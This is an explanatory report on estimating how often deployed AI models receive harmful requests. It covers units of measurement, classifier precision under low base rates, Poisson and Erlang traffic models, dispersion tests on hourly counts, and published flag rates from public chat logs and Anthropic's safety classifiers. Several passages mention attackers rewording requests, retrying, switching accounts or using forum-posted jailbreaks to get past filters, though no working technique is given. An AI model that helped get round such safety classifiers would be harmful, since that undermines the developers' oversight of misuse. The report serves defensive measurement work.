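# Estimating how often deployed AI models receive harmful requests when attackers arrive in bursts

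## What counts as a harmful request, and what is its base rate?

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that built it can use, through a chat application or an API (an interface that lets other software send it text). Most of their requests are harmless, but in a small share they ask for help with fraud, hacking, weapons or other things the developer forbids. The base rate of harmful requests is that share, measured over a stated period. Developers need it to decide how many human reviewers to hire and how strictly to set their automatic filters, and to estimate how much risk a new model adds. The rate is hard to estimate, partly because harmful requests are rare and partly because they tend to come in bursts. One determined attacker can send more of them in an afternoon than all other users send in a week.

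### From policy to flag

A request counts as harmful if a written policy classes it as seeking harmful help, whether or not the model complies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, forbids malware, weapons design, scams and much else. It applies to anyone who submits inputs, including people who reach Claude through another company's product.

The policy needs to be stated because policies change. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) describes a ban, announced on October 8, on extreme, purposeless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. A count for December would include conversations that a count for October left out, even if users behaved the same way. Policies also differ in breadth. *Baszta* (2026) compares a Polish safety classifier with two broader ones, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which also cover privacy, intellectual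 property and elections. When either of them flags a request in one of those categories, the flag is an error under the Polish scheme but may be correct under the broader classifier's scheme.

The wording of a request doesn't always show whether it is harmful. Anthropic allows security testing with the permission of the system's owner, so the same text can be acceptable from one person and break the rules from another. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and sorted prompts by intent into benign, dual-use (apparently legitimate, but dangerous if answered in enough detail) and malicious. They judged intent from the prompt alone. They acknowledge that intent is partly subjective and that their classifier leans conservative, labelling some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.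 Using that classifier to count malicious requests would probably give too high a number.

There is too much traffic for people to read, so developers use classifiers, which are programs, often language models themselves, that check each request for a particular kind of harm and flag suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once over trillions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Based on their output, Anthropic may add steering instructions to the model's prompt, stop a reply, or warn or close an account. In an older page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, the company says it also queues human reviews to audit the automated systems and decide edge cases.

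A flag marks a request as suspected of being harmful, so counting flags or blocks does not give the number of harmful requests. Anthropic tells users in its policy that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

### Requests and answers

Harmful replies need to be counted separately from harmful requests. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, collected 1,250 prompts and the replies that two production models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, gave with content filters switched off. Annotators rated each prompt and each reply independently on a four-step severity scale. Of the harmful prompts, 89.3% drew a reply rated less severe than the prompt, and only about one in eight drew a harmful reply. Of the 141 harmful replies, 32 followed prompts that the annotators had rated safe, though 29 of those 32 were at the lowest harmful level. Annotators wrote the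 prompts by hand to cover the whole scale, so, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the study does not show how common harmful requests are in real use.

The safety scores that developers publish mostly measure how models respond to harmful requests, not how often they receive them. In its August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a "harmless response rate" of 98.76% on test requests that violate its policy. That score would be the same whether such requests made up one in a hundred live requests or one in a million. Better refusals reduce the number of harmful answers but leave the number of harmful requests unchanged, or raise it if people try again after a refusal.

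### Shares, hourly rates and people

The amount of misuse can mean the share of requests that are harmful, the number of harmful requests per unit of time (the arrival rate), or the number of actors sending them. An actor is the person or organisation behind one or more accounts. These three measures can move in different directions.

In a hypothetical example, 50,000 accounts send 1,000,000 requests in one day, and 1,000 of those requests are harmful. One actor with 30 accounts sends 900 of the harmful requests, and 100 unconnected people with one account each send the other 100.

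| Quantity | Whole day | Without the one actor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of requests | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Share of accounts that sent a harmful request | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Harmful requests per hour, daily average | 42 | 4 |
| Actors who sent a harmful request | 101 | 100 |

Removing one actor cuts the share of requests tenfold but barely changes the number of actors. If the same actor had sent 9,000 requests instead of 900, the share of requests would have risen to about 0.9%, while the share of accounts would have stayed at 0.26%. All of these are legitimate base rates, and which one to use depends on the decision. Hourly arrivals are useful for staffing a review desk, accounts for planning suspensions, and actors for judging how many people want to do harm. A base rate quoted without its unit is close to useless. The number of actors is the only figure in the table that a developer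 cannot read off its logs, because nothing in them marks the 30 accounts as belonging together. A developer that failed to link them would report 130 actors.

OpenAI has published both per-user and per-message rates for the same phenomenon, although the rates concern distress, not misuse. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The technology site Gizmodo used OpenAI's totals to convert these shares into about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week, or roughly three messages per person. The user percentage is seven times the message percentage because one such message is enough to count a user, while the user's other messages lower the share of messages that count. OpenAI's two figures for suicide differ in definition as well as unit.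 The user figure (0.15%) covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure (0.05%) covers explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent.

Harmful use can also be measured by revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports, citing the company's share-offering prospectus, that customers whose use broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The harmful share of requests could be far smaller, because this figure weights customers by how much they spend and, as reported, counts all revenue from those accounts, including from harmless use.

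A per-request base rate misses harm that is visible only when requests are considered together. In a post on context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI points out that a request that seems ordinary on its own can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for account-level concerns, because some violations, such as automated influence operations, may be apparent only in aggregate.

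### Why the base rate decides what a flag is worth

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves unflagged. Reviewers care about a third number, precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the relation, with *p* for the harmful share of requests:

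$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Suppose a classifier has 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000, so about 9% of its flags are correct. If a burst raises the harmful share of the million to 1%, the same classifier flags 9,500 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones, and about 91% of its flags are correct.

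The invented day falls in between, with 950 correct flags and 999 false ones, a precision of 49%. But about 855 of the correct flags are on requests from the same actor. Once reviewers have dealt with that actor, about 9% of the remaining flags are correct, as on a quiet day. The calculation also assumes that the classifier catches 95% of a burst, which may be unrealistic. If the 900 requests are variants of one text, the classifier may well catch nearly all of them or almost none.

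Security researchers met this problem long before language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If its false-alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, like that of the classifier above, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer facing such alarms would soon learn to ignore them. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption and named measuring it as future work. His example also contains the unit problem, since two intrusions produce twenty intrusive records.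 Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found the fallacy still in effect and saw no clear understanding in the field of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

Test sets hide how much precision falls when harmful requests are rare, because a large share of their examples are harmful. One of the two sets in *Baszta* is 43.7% harmful and the other is entirely harmful. An earlier comparison that *Baszta* cites used real user traffic, where a few percent of inputs were harmful. It put the precision of one small Qwen3Guard model at 11.4% and that of Bielik Guard, a narrower Polish classifier, at 77.7%. To account for this, *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety API, also calculates precision at assumed harmful shares of 1%, 5% and 10%. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to language models that judge whether other models'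 outputs contain hidden manipulation. It finds that precision has already fallen sharply at a prevalence of 5%, which is 500 times the quiet-day share in the invented example.

A detector's precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic it receives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One of them has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranks a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. When attacks make up 2% of cases, its precision is 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the calculated precision is 0.004. The 0.076 figure comes from a test in which 27% of the harmless cases were hard. Precision rises to 0.117 with only ordinary harmless cases and drops to 0.039 with only hard ones. Specificity measured on one population of users may therefore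 not hold for another, so a developer estimating a base rate from flags has to correct for classifier error with figures from its own traffic. On the quiet day above, the raw flag count overstates the number of harmful requests elevenfold.

### Independent arrivals, and three ways they fail

The simplest way to model harmful requests over time is the Poisson process, which the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang applied to telephone calls in 1909. Requests arrive at a given average rate, and one arrival doesn't change the chance of another. When the rate is constant, the variance of the counts (the average squared distance from their mean) equals the mean, so the index of dispersion (the variance divided by the mean) is 1. Bursts raise the index above 1.

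The 100 unconnected people in the example might fit this model reasonably well, at about four requests an hour, give or take two, but the whole day does not. For 1,000 independent requests, a Poisson process predicts about 42 an hour, seldom fewer than 29 or more than 55. If the large actor worked for two hours, those two hours would each have about 454 harmful requests and the other 22 about four each, so no hour would be close to the average. The index of dispersion would be around 370.

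Retries are one cause of bursts. A fresh attempt is the first request with a given harmful aim, and a retry is a later request with the same aim, sent after a refusal, a block or an unsatisfactory answer. If the large actor had 12 aims, the 900 requests contain 12 fresh attempts and 888 retries. These requests don't follow a Poisson process, because each refusal makes another request more likely.

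Coordination produces the same clumping across accounts. A campaign is a set of requests sent by one actor, or by cooperating actors, for one purpose. Its accounts start and stop together because one script or group runs them, so 30 such accounts amount to one observation of user behaviour rather than 30. Anthropic's policy bans coordinating malicious activity across accounts and, separately, evading a suspension by opening a new account or using an existing one.

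Adaptation is harder to model because it makes the arrival rate depend on what the developer does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases that the company calls untypical of misuse, says that sophisticated and persistent actors continuously test the company's safeguards and try to evade detection. After a block, an attacker can reword the request, change accounts or go to another company's model. If flags drop in the week after a new filter goes live, the count alone doesn't show whether attackers gave up or found wording that the classifier misses.

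## When do telephone-traffic models fit requests to a deployed model?

Telephone-traffic models fit harmful requests when many unconnected people each send a few. They stop fitting when one sender sends much of the traffic, or when a single event prompts many people to send requests at once. Developers can check their own logs for bursts with a short calculation on hourly counts.

### What Erlang assumed

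According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Erlang, Agner Krarup*, Erlang's 1909 paper on telephone calls showed that if calls originate at random, the number of calls in any interval follows a Poisson distribution and the gaps between calls follow an exponential distribution. Exponential gaps are memoryless, which means the expected wait for the next call is the same however long an operator has already waited.

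Erlang's most important paper, published in 1917, gave formulas for loss and waiting time, according to Plus' *Agner Krarup Erlang (1878 - 1929)*. Both formulas use the amount of traffic offered to the exchange, measured today in erlangs. The number of erlangs, *E*, is the arrival rate multiplied by the average call length. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) describes *E* as the number of arrivals per service time. Four 15-minute calls an hour make 1 erlang, enough to keep one line constantly busy if each call began as the previous one ended.

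They don't, so an exchange with one line turns some callers away. The Erlang B formula gives the share of calls that find all *m* lines busy:

$$B(E, m) = \frac{E^m / m!}{\sum_{k=0}^{m} E^k / k!}$$

With 1 erlang of traffic, a phone system turns away half of calls if it has one line, 20% if it has two and 1.5% if it has four. The same calculation applies to a team of human reviewers who each spend 15 minutes on a flagged request, if requests that arrive when every reviewer is busy go unreviewed.

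The Erlang B formula assumes that calls arrive independently, at a constant average rate that the engineer knows, and that a caller who finds every line busy gives up for good. Erlang's other main formula, Erlang C, lets callers wait for as long as it takes, but it requires exponentially distributed call lengths, which Erlang B does not.

The Erlang B assumption that deployed models most clearly violate is that blocked callers give up. People who get an error message usually try again, as do many who get a refusal. Telephone engineers model repeated calls with retrial queues instead. Erlang B also can't predict how often a safety filter will refuse requests, because it models calls blocked when all the lines are full, whereas a filter blocks requests because of their content.

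Erlang's blocking formula also assumes that each call has a line to itself. A reviewer reading one case at a time fits this assumption, but the computers that run language models don't, because they process many requests together in batches. The blocking formula is therefore useful mainly for review desks, while the Poisson model of arrivals is the useful part of Erlang's work for estimating how often harmful requests arrive.

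### Why unconnected users look random

The Poisson model worked for telephone traffic even though people don't phone at random. A result named after the Swedish engineer Conny Palm and the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin explains why. It applies to a large number of independent sources, where each source's gaps between events are independent draws from one distribution. That distribution can differ between sources and need not be exponential. As the number of sources grows, the combined stream approaches a Poisson process, provided the total rate stays finite and the chance that any particular source sends something in a given window shrinks towards zero. Individual habits stop mattering because hardly any source contributes more than one event to the window.

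Grigelionis proved a later version of the theorem in 1963 that makes that last point explicit. It requires that the chance of a source sending two or more events in the window, summed over all sources, go to zero (Chen and Xia, 2009, *Poisson process approximation for dependent superposition of point processes*).

Real services have a finite number of users, so it helps to know how close to Poisson the counts should be. Chen and Xia derive bounds for this. In the simplest case the sources are independent and source *i* sends one request in the window with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and otherwise none. If *λ* is the sum of these probabilities, then

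$$\text{distance from Poisson} \le \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda} \sum_i p_i^2$$

The distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of counts. Suppose each of the 100 unconnected people in the invented day above sends one harmful request in an hour picked at random. Then each *p<sub>i</sub>* is 1/24, *λ* is about 4.2 and the bound is 0.04. If a developer used the Poisson distribution to calculate the chance of, say, ten or more requests in an hour, the result would be off by at most four percentage points.

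The large actor in the same example sent about 450 requests an hour for two hours. This violates the condition on a user sending two or more requests, and adding ordinary users doesn't fix that while the actor is still sending.

Requests from different users are not independent when the same event prompts them. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak (a wording that gets past a model's safeguards) on a popular forum, and 300 readers try it that evening. Each reader sends one request, so no single source contributes much of the traffic, but the requests still arrive in a burst. Television advertisements that ask viewers to call a number cause the same problem for telephone networks.

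Even mild coordination between senders makes these models fit noticeably worse. If the 100 people were really 50 pairs of accounts, and both accounts in a pair always sent in the same hour, every hourly count would be even and the index of dispersion would be almost 2. Chen and Xia's bound for dependent sources adds the probability that linked sources send together. For these pairs the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

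### A test on hourly counts

The dispersion test checks whether a set of counts varies more than a constant-rate Poisson process would allow. Suppose a developer logs these numbers of harmful requests in ten successive hours: 4, 6, 5, 3, 7, 5, 4, 6, 5 and 55. The mean is 10. The squared differences from the mean add up to 2,262, and dividing by nine (one less than the number of counts) gives a variance of about 251. Dividing the variance by the mean gives an index of dispersion of about 25.

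To judge whether that is too much for chance, divide the sum of squared differences by the mean:

$$\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\bar{x}} = \frac{2262}{10} \approx 226$$

If the counts came from a constant-rate Poisson process, this statistic would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom, and it would exceed 16.9 only about 5% of the time. Its actual value is 226, so the developer can confidently rule out the constant-rate model.

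Almost all of the excess comes from the final hour. Without it, the mean is 5, the statistic falls to 2.4 and the test no longer rejects the model. (The nine remaining counts are in fact slightly too even. A Poisson process would produce a statistic that low only about 3% of the time, which is the sort of thing that happens when someone makes up the numbers.)

The test can detect that something is wrong but can't identify the cause. One person sending 50 requests and 50 people following the same forum post would produce the same ten counts. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to look at which accounts sent the requests and how similar the texts are.

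A third possible cause is the daily cycle of use. A rate that rises and falls with the time of day makes the counts vary more than a constant rate would, even if every request is independent of the others. Suppose harmful requests follow a Poisson process at 2 an hour for twelve night hours and 10 an hour for twelve day hours. The mean hourly count is 6. The variance is 22, of which 6 comes from chance and 16 from the difference between day and night, so the index of dispersion is about 3.7. For one day of hourly counts, the test statistic would be around 87, against a critical value of 35.2.

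The remedy is to compare each count with what is normal for that hour. The developer estimates an expected count *μ<sub>i</sub>* for each hour of the week from earlier weeks and then calculates

$$\sum_i \frac{(x_i - \mu_i)^2}{\mu_i}$$

A count of 11 in a daytime hour adds 4.2 to the statistic when compared with the overall mean of 6, but only 0.1 when compared with the daytime mean of 10. A burst of 55 in the same hour still adds about 200. Because the expected counts come from other weeks, the degrees of freedom equal the number of counts tested.

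A burst in the earlier weeks would raise the expected count and help hide a new one, so the median is a safer baseline than the mean. In the ten counts above, the median is 5 and the mean is 10. A baseline from only a few weeks is also uncertain. With averages over four weeks, the statistic is about a quarter too high, and the developer should divide it by 1.25. No form of averaging helps if an attacker's script runs at three o'clock every morning, because its requests become part of the normal count for that hour and are removed along with the cycle.

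If the counts still fail once the cycle is out, the developer needs a model that allows for clustering, such as the negative binomial.

### What traffic to language models looks like

Several groups have published records of real requests to language models, mainly to help engineers size their computer systems. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) is an early one that covers ChatGPT and GPT-4 and is now mostly of historical interest. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers a far larger set of requests from the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba. Two more records appeared in July and August 2026. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a marketplace for computing power, and *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers a full year of requests to a platform that hosts other people's models.

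| Study | Source | Period | Requests | Measure of burstiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One regional provider on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with over 3,000 users | 213 days | 10.31 million | Gaps between requests, in 20-minute windows |
| Xiang and colleagues | Alibaba Cloud, 12 models | 4 months | 3.54 billion | Gaps between requests, in windows of 5 and 20 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Global marketplace, 57 models | 4 months | 1.48 billion | Requests per second, in 5-minute windows |
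| Nixon and colleagues | Hosting platform, 9,174 models and 314,970 users | April 2025 to April 2026 | 6.12 billion | Gaps between requests, for each model |

The studies of gaps between requests measure burstiness with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. A Poisson process has exponential gaps, so its CV is 1, and burstier traffic has a higher CV. If the gaps are independent, the index of dispersion over a long window is roughly the square of the CV, so a CV of 2 corresponds to an index of about 4.

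By this measure, much of the traffic is bursty. Nixon and colleagues find a CV above 1 for most of the models they study, both busy and quiet. Xiang and colleagues often find the same at Alibaba, where no single alternative to the exponential distribution fits every model best.

The exceptions are mostly services where people type the requests. A role-playing model at Alibaba stayed non-bursty for the whole day that Xiang and colleagues examined, while a large general-purpose model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday but non-bursty by Thursday. They suggest that the first model's requests come from people using chatbots, and that the second also receives batches of requests from programs. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar difference between chat traffic, which rose in working hours and fell at night and at weekends, and API traffic, which came in irregular, dense bursts that they suspected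 were automated. Even the chat traffic wasn't always smooth over short periods, because its burstiness varied sharply within the working day.

DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, gave one of the best fits to a Poisson process in Xiang and colleagues' data, with a CV mostly close to 1 or below. It fit well even though about a tenth of its requests belonged to conversations of several turns, where each follow-up question depends on the one before it. There were 57,205 such conversations in twelve hours, with a typical gap of around 100 seconds between turns. Many conversations overlapped and each contributed little at any moment, so the Palm–Khintchine result seems to hold well enough. A CV near 1 is therefore weak evidence that individual requests are independent.

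### A few clients cause most of the bursts

A few clients can account for much of a model's traffic. For one small Alibaba model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests over two days. Xiang and colleagues trace most of the changes in that model's traffic to its largest clients. A burst on the Tuesday night coincided with a peak in the request rate of one large client with bursty traffic. DeepSeek-R1's traffic was less concentrated, but 10 of its 25,913 clients still sent half the requests. A client in this study may be a whole application with thousands of users, so these figures exaggerate how much any one person contributes.

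Ignoring these differences between clients can make a traffic model underestimate the servers needed. Xiang and colleagues generated artificial traffic in two ways and used each to estimate how many servers a real ten-minute stretch of 30,000 requests would need. For one pair of response-time targets, the real traffic required 24 servers. Traffic that matched only the overall statistics gave an estimate of 12, and traffic simulated client by client gave 25.

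Nixon and colleagues found two further departures from the Poisson model. First, among the bursty models, gaps between requests tended to be followed by gaps of similar length, so busy and quiet spells persisted. The CV understates how much hourly counts vary there, because it doesn't depend on the order of the gaps. Second, about half of all repeat requests from one user to one model arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, and around 80% within ten seconds. People don't type that fast, so much of this traffic presumably comes from software, and it is far from the sparse sources that the theorem requires.

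Users of one popular model on the platform appear not to have acted independently. The model had little traffic early in a 30-day window, and then many users became active at about the same times. Nixon and colleagues suggest that these may be related accounts or coordinated applications, perhaps spreading their requests over several accounts to stay under the platform's limits. A new release or a popular post could produce a similar pattern, so this explanation is only plausible. Still, it suggests that a developer could see coordinated accounts even in ordinary traffic.

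Zhang and colleagues also report bursts, but their figures are harder to interpret because they calculate the CV of the number of requests in each second. For a Poisson process averaging *m* requests a second, that CV is 1/√*m* rather than 1, so it falls as traffic grows. They find that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters have the lowest CV but the largest jumps from one second to the next, while very large models have a high CV and smaller jumps. They take this as evidence of two kinds of burstiness, but a Poisson process would produce the same contrast if the small models received more requests, because the average squared jump is 2*m* and so rises with traffic as the CV falls.

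The estimate of how much traffic falls into short peaks has a similar weakness, because chance alone puts a larger share of requests into the busiest seconds when requests are less frequent. The busiest 5% of seconds hold about 9.5% of an hour's requests in the least bursty group of models, and up to 15–18% for the small models. A Poisson process would put about 17% of its requests into those seconds if it averaged one request a second, and about 6% if it averaged 100. The whole marketplace averaged roughly 140 requests a second. If the small models received even a few dozen of those, their peaks are well beyond what chance would produce.

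Zhang and colleagues also give the index of dispersion per millisecond, which is 1.13 for the small models and 0.11 or less for the rest. The table presumably leaves out empty milliseconds, because every group in it averages at least one request per millisecond, or 1,000 a second, while the marketplace averages 140 a second. Nearly all of the remaining milliseconds contain exactly one request, which pushes the index towards zero however the requests arrive. The low figures are therefore probably not evidence that requests arrive at regular intervals.

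The daily cycle also differs between services. Alibaba's traffic peaked in the afternoon. Nixon and colleagues' platform was busiest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC), and its total volume also rose and fell over the year. Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily cycle in volume, which they attribute to the service having customers all over the world. So a developer running the dispersion test has to estimate the cycle from its own logs and update it.

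### Harmful requests among all the others

All four records cover requests of every kind without marking which were harmful, so they don't show how harmful requests arrive. Zhang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 requests by purpose, but their ten categories are subjects such as science, law and role-playing, and don't include misuse.

Being rare is not enough to make harmful requests close to Poisson. *The law of thin processes* (2025) covers events that are selected at random. It proves that if you combine *n* independent copies of a stream of events and then keep each event with probability 1/*n*, the result approaches a Poisson process as *n* grows. Random selection breaks up bursts because it seldom keeps two events from the same one. If the full traffic has an index of dispersion *I* and each request has the same independent chance *q* of being selected, the selected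 requests have an index of 1 + *q*(*I* − 1). With *I* at 25 and one request in 10,000 selected, the index is 1.002, close to the Poisson value of 1.

However, harmful requests aren't a random selection of all requests. Whether a request is harmful depends heavily on who sent it, and a person who has just sent a harmful request is much more likely than average to send another. Counting only harmful requests therefore keeps an attacker's burst whole while removing the harmless traffic around it.

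The formula does apply to logs. If a developer stored a random 1% of its requests, the index of 25 from the ten hourly counts would fall to about 1.24, and the developer might wrongly conclude that harmful traffic was close to Poisson.

A burst can be just as hard to see in total traffic. In the invented day, the service averaged 41,667 requests an hour. The large actor's 450 requests raised the total in each of its two active hours by about 1%. Even if all the other traffic were Poisson, the hourly totals would pass the dispersion test more often than not, although the harmful requests alone would fail it badly.

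## What do published figures show about harmful requests?

Published figures for harmful use range from about 0.04% of queries to about 6% of conversations. Much of that gap comes from whose traffic the researchers had, what they counted as harmful and which classifier they used. Outside researchers work from public chat logs, while developers can also run classifiers on live traffic and count the accounts they ban. The figures below are shares or half-year totals, so they can't be used to test for bursts, which requires hourly or daily counts.

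### Public chat logs

WildChat is a public log of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to let researchers publish their chats in return for free access. OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for sexual content, harassment, violence and similar categories, flagged 6.05% of the user messages. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) quotes that figure alongside 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, another log that the WildChat team ran through the same service.

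WildChat probably attracted more misuse than an ordinary chat service. *Trust No Bot*, a study of what people disclose to chatbots, warns that the way WildChat was built may have encouraged sensitive or disallowed uses. For example, someone who fears losing a ChatGPT account risks less by making such requests on a free research site.

These percentages measure toxicity, which overlaps only partly with harmful requests as a usage policy defines them. An explicit story counts as toxic, while a polite request for a phishing email may not. Of the flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 62% were flagged for sexual content and 39% for harassment. The five categories reported for that log don't include fraud, hacking or weapons design.

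Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the log for *LMSYS-Chat-1M* between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could chat with 25 models and compare them. The service flagged 54,427 of the million conversations, or 5.4%. This is higher than the 3.08% of user messages partly because a conversation counts if the service flags any message in it, including the model's replies. Zheng and colleagues expect the true share to be higher still, because they found many harmful conversations that the service had missed.

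The flagged share also varies a lot between models on the same site. Users sent a flagged message in 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.0% of those with GPT-4 and 22.8% of those with Vicuna-33B, an open model. About nine in ten of the flagged Vicuna-33B conversations involved sexual content. Across the seven models that Zheng and colleagues compare, Vicuna-33B had 5% of all conversations but 26% of those with flagged user messages. Leaving it out lowers the flagged share for the group from 4.4% to 3.4%.

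The counts don't show how many people produced the 7,083 flagged Vicuna-33B conversations. A few persistent users could have produced most of them, or word may have spread that the model would write explicit stories. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts elsewhere in the log, which they suspect came from scripts. The site's purpose also matters. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe the models and tend to send adversarial and explicit prompts early.

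More recent logs consist of conversations that people chose to publish. Yan and colleagues gathered 142,808 of them from links to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, covering April 2023 to October 2025. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9% of user messages, and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, flagged 4.1%. The tools also rank the platforms differently. Claude had the highest share of toxic user messages by Detoxify's scores (5.6%) but the second lowest by OpenAI's (2.7%). The Claude figures come from only 946 conversations, so neither ranking is strong evidence.

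*sharetrawl* (2026), an extension of ShareChat, had grown to 244,484 shared conversations by September 2026. Two language models read almost all of them and flagged 6.15%. The models labelled 84% of the flagged conversations as misinformation, and since they read the replies as well as the requests, a false answer to an innocent question could presumably count. The 6.15% therefore measures something different from the WildChat figure, though the two are close. Only 483 conversations (about 0.2% of those scored) had a label for cyber misuse, and 326 (about 0.13%) had one for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

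The same collection allows a fairly direct comparison of two classifiers. Detoxify and Llama Guard 3 each scored 1,985,426 messages from users and models. Detoxify flagged 1.69% and Llama Guard 4.80%, nearly three times as many. Part of the difference comes from the cutoffs. The maintainers counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it at 0.5 or more, while Yan and colleagues, following the WildChat team, had used 0.1.

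| Log | Period | Whose conversations | Unit | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to May 2024 | Users of a free chatbot who agreed to publication | User messages | 6.05% (OpenAI moderation) |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | Visitors to a site for comparing models | User messages | 3.08% (OpenAI moderation) |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | Visitors to a site for comparing models | Conversations | 5.4% (OpenAI moderation) |
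| ShareChat | April 2023 to October 2025 | People who published a link | User messages | 2.9% (OpenAI moderation), 4.1% (Detoxify) |
| sharetrawl | Mostly 2025 and 2026 | People who published a link | Conversations | 6.15% (two language models) |
| sharetrawl | Mostly 2025 and 2026 | People who published a link | User and model messages | 1.69% (Detoxify), 4.80% (Llama Guard 3) |

Shared links are a poor guide to serious misuse. People share conversations that are funny, impressive or outrageous, but someone planning a fraud has good reason to keep theirs private. Shared links can also leave out failed attempts, because a user who needs forty tries to get past a model's safeguards may post only the one that worked.

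To study bursts, researchers need to know who sent each message and when. WildChat records both, using a scrambled IP address as a proxy for the user. LMSYS-Chat-1M gives the model, text, language and moderation result for each conversation, but not the sender or time. ShareChat gives a time for each message only in its ChatGPT and Grok conversations, and a count of users only for its Perplexity conversations. Researchers can compare toxicity shares across all three datasets, but only WildChat lets them check whether the same sender came back.

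### Flag rates on live traffic

Anthropic has published flag rates for its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the classifiers don't cover most of what the company's usage policy forbids.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a classifier. An early prototype, tuned to stop as many attacks as possible, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version built on the same rules refused about 1.74%. A third version, with rules about chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or 19 extra refusals. The refusal rate fell by a factor of 25 between the first two versions because the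 classifier changed, not because interest in weapons fell, so almost all of the prototype's refusals must have been mistakes.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a next-generation system silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, which was an increase in refusals per conversation rather than the share of queries flagged. A long conversation gives a classifier many chances to flag something, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change of unit.

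Even within one system, the rate depends on where the developer counts. In the new system, a lightweight check on the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second, more accurate classifier. The first stage passed on about 5.5% of traffic, 110 times as much as the system finally flagged. A report could give the first figure as "suspicious traffic" or the second as "blocked traffic" for the same month.

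Developers also partly determine the flag rate, because they decide how high a classifier's score for an exchange must be to trigger a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold for several of the systems they tested so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat. A flag rate near 0.1% on similar traffic would mainly reflect that choice.

One of those systems, a single classifier that reads requests and replies together, flagged only 0.038% of production queries. If the two rates use comparable units, the classifier flagged WildChat traffic about 2.6 times as often. That fits the suspicion that WildChat attracted unusual users, although harmless chemistry questions could also explain some of the difference.

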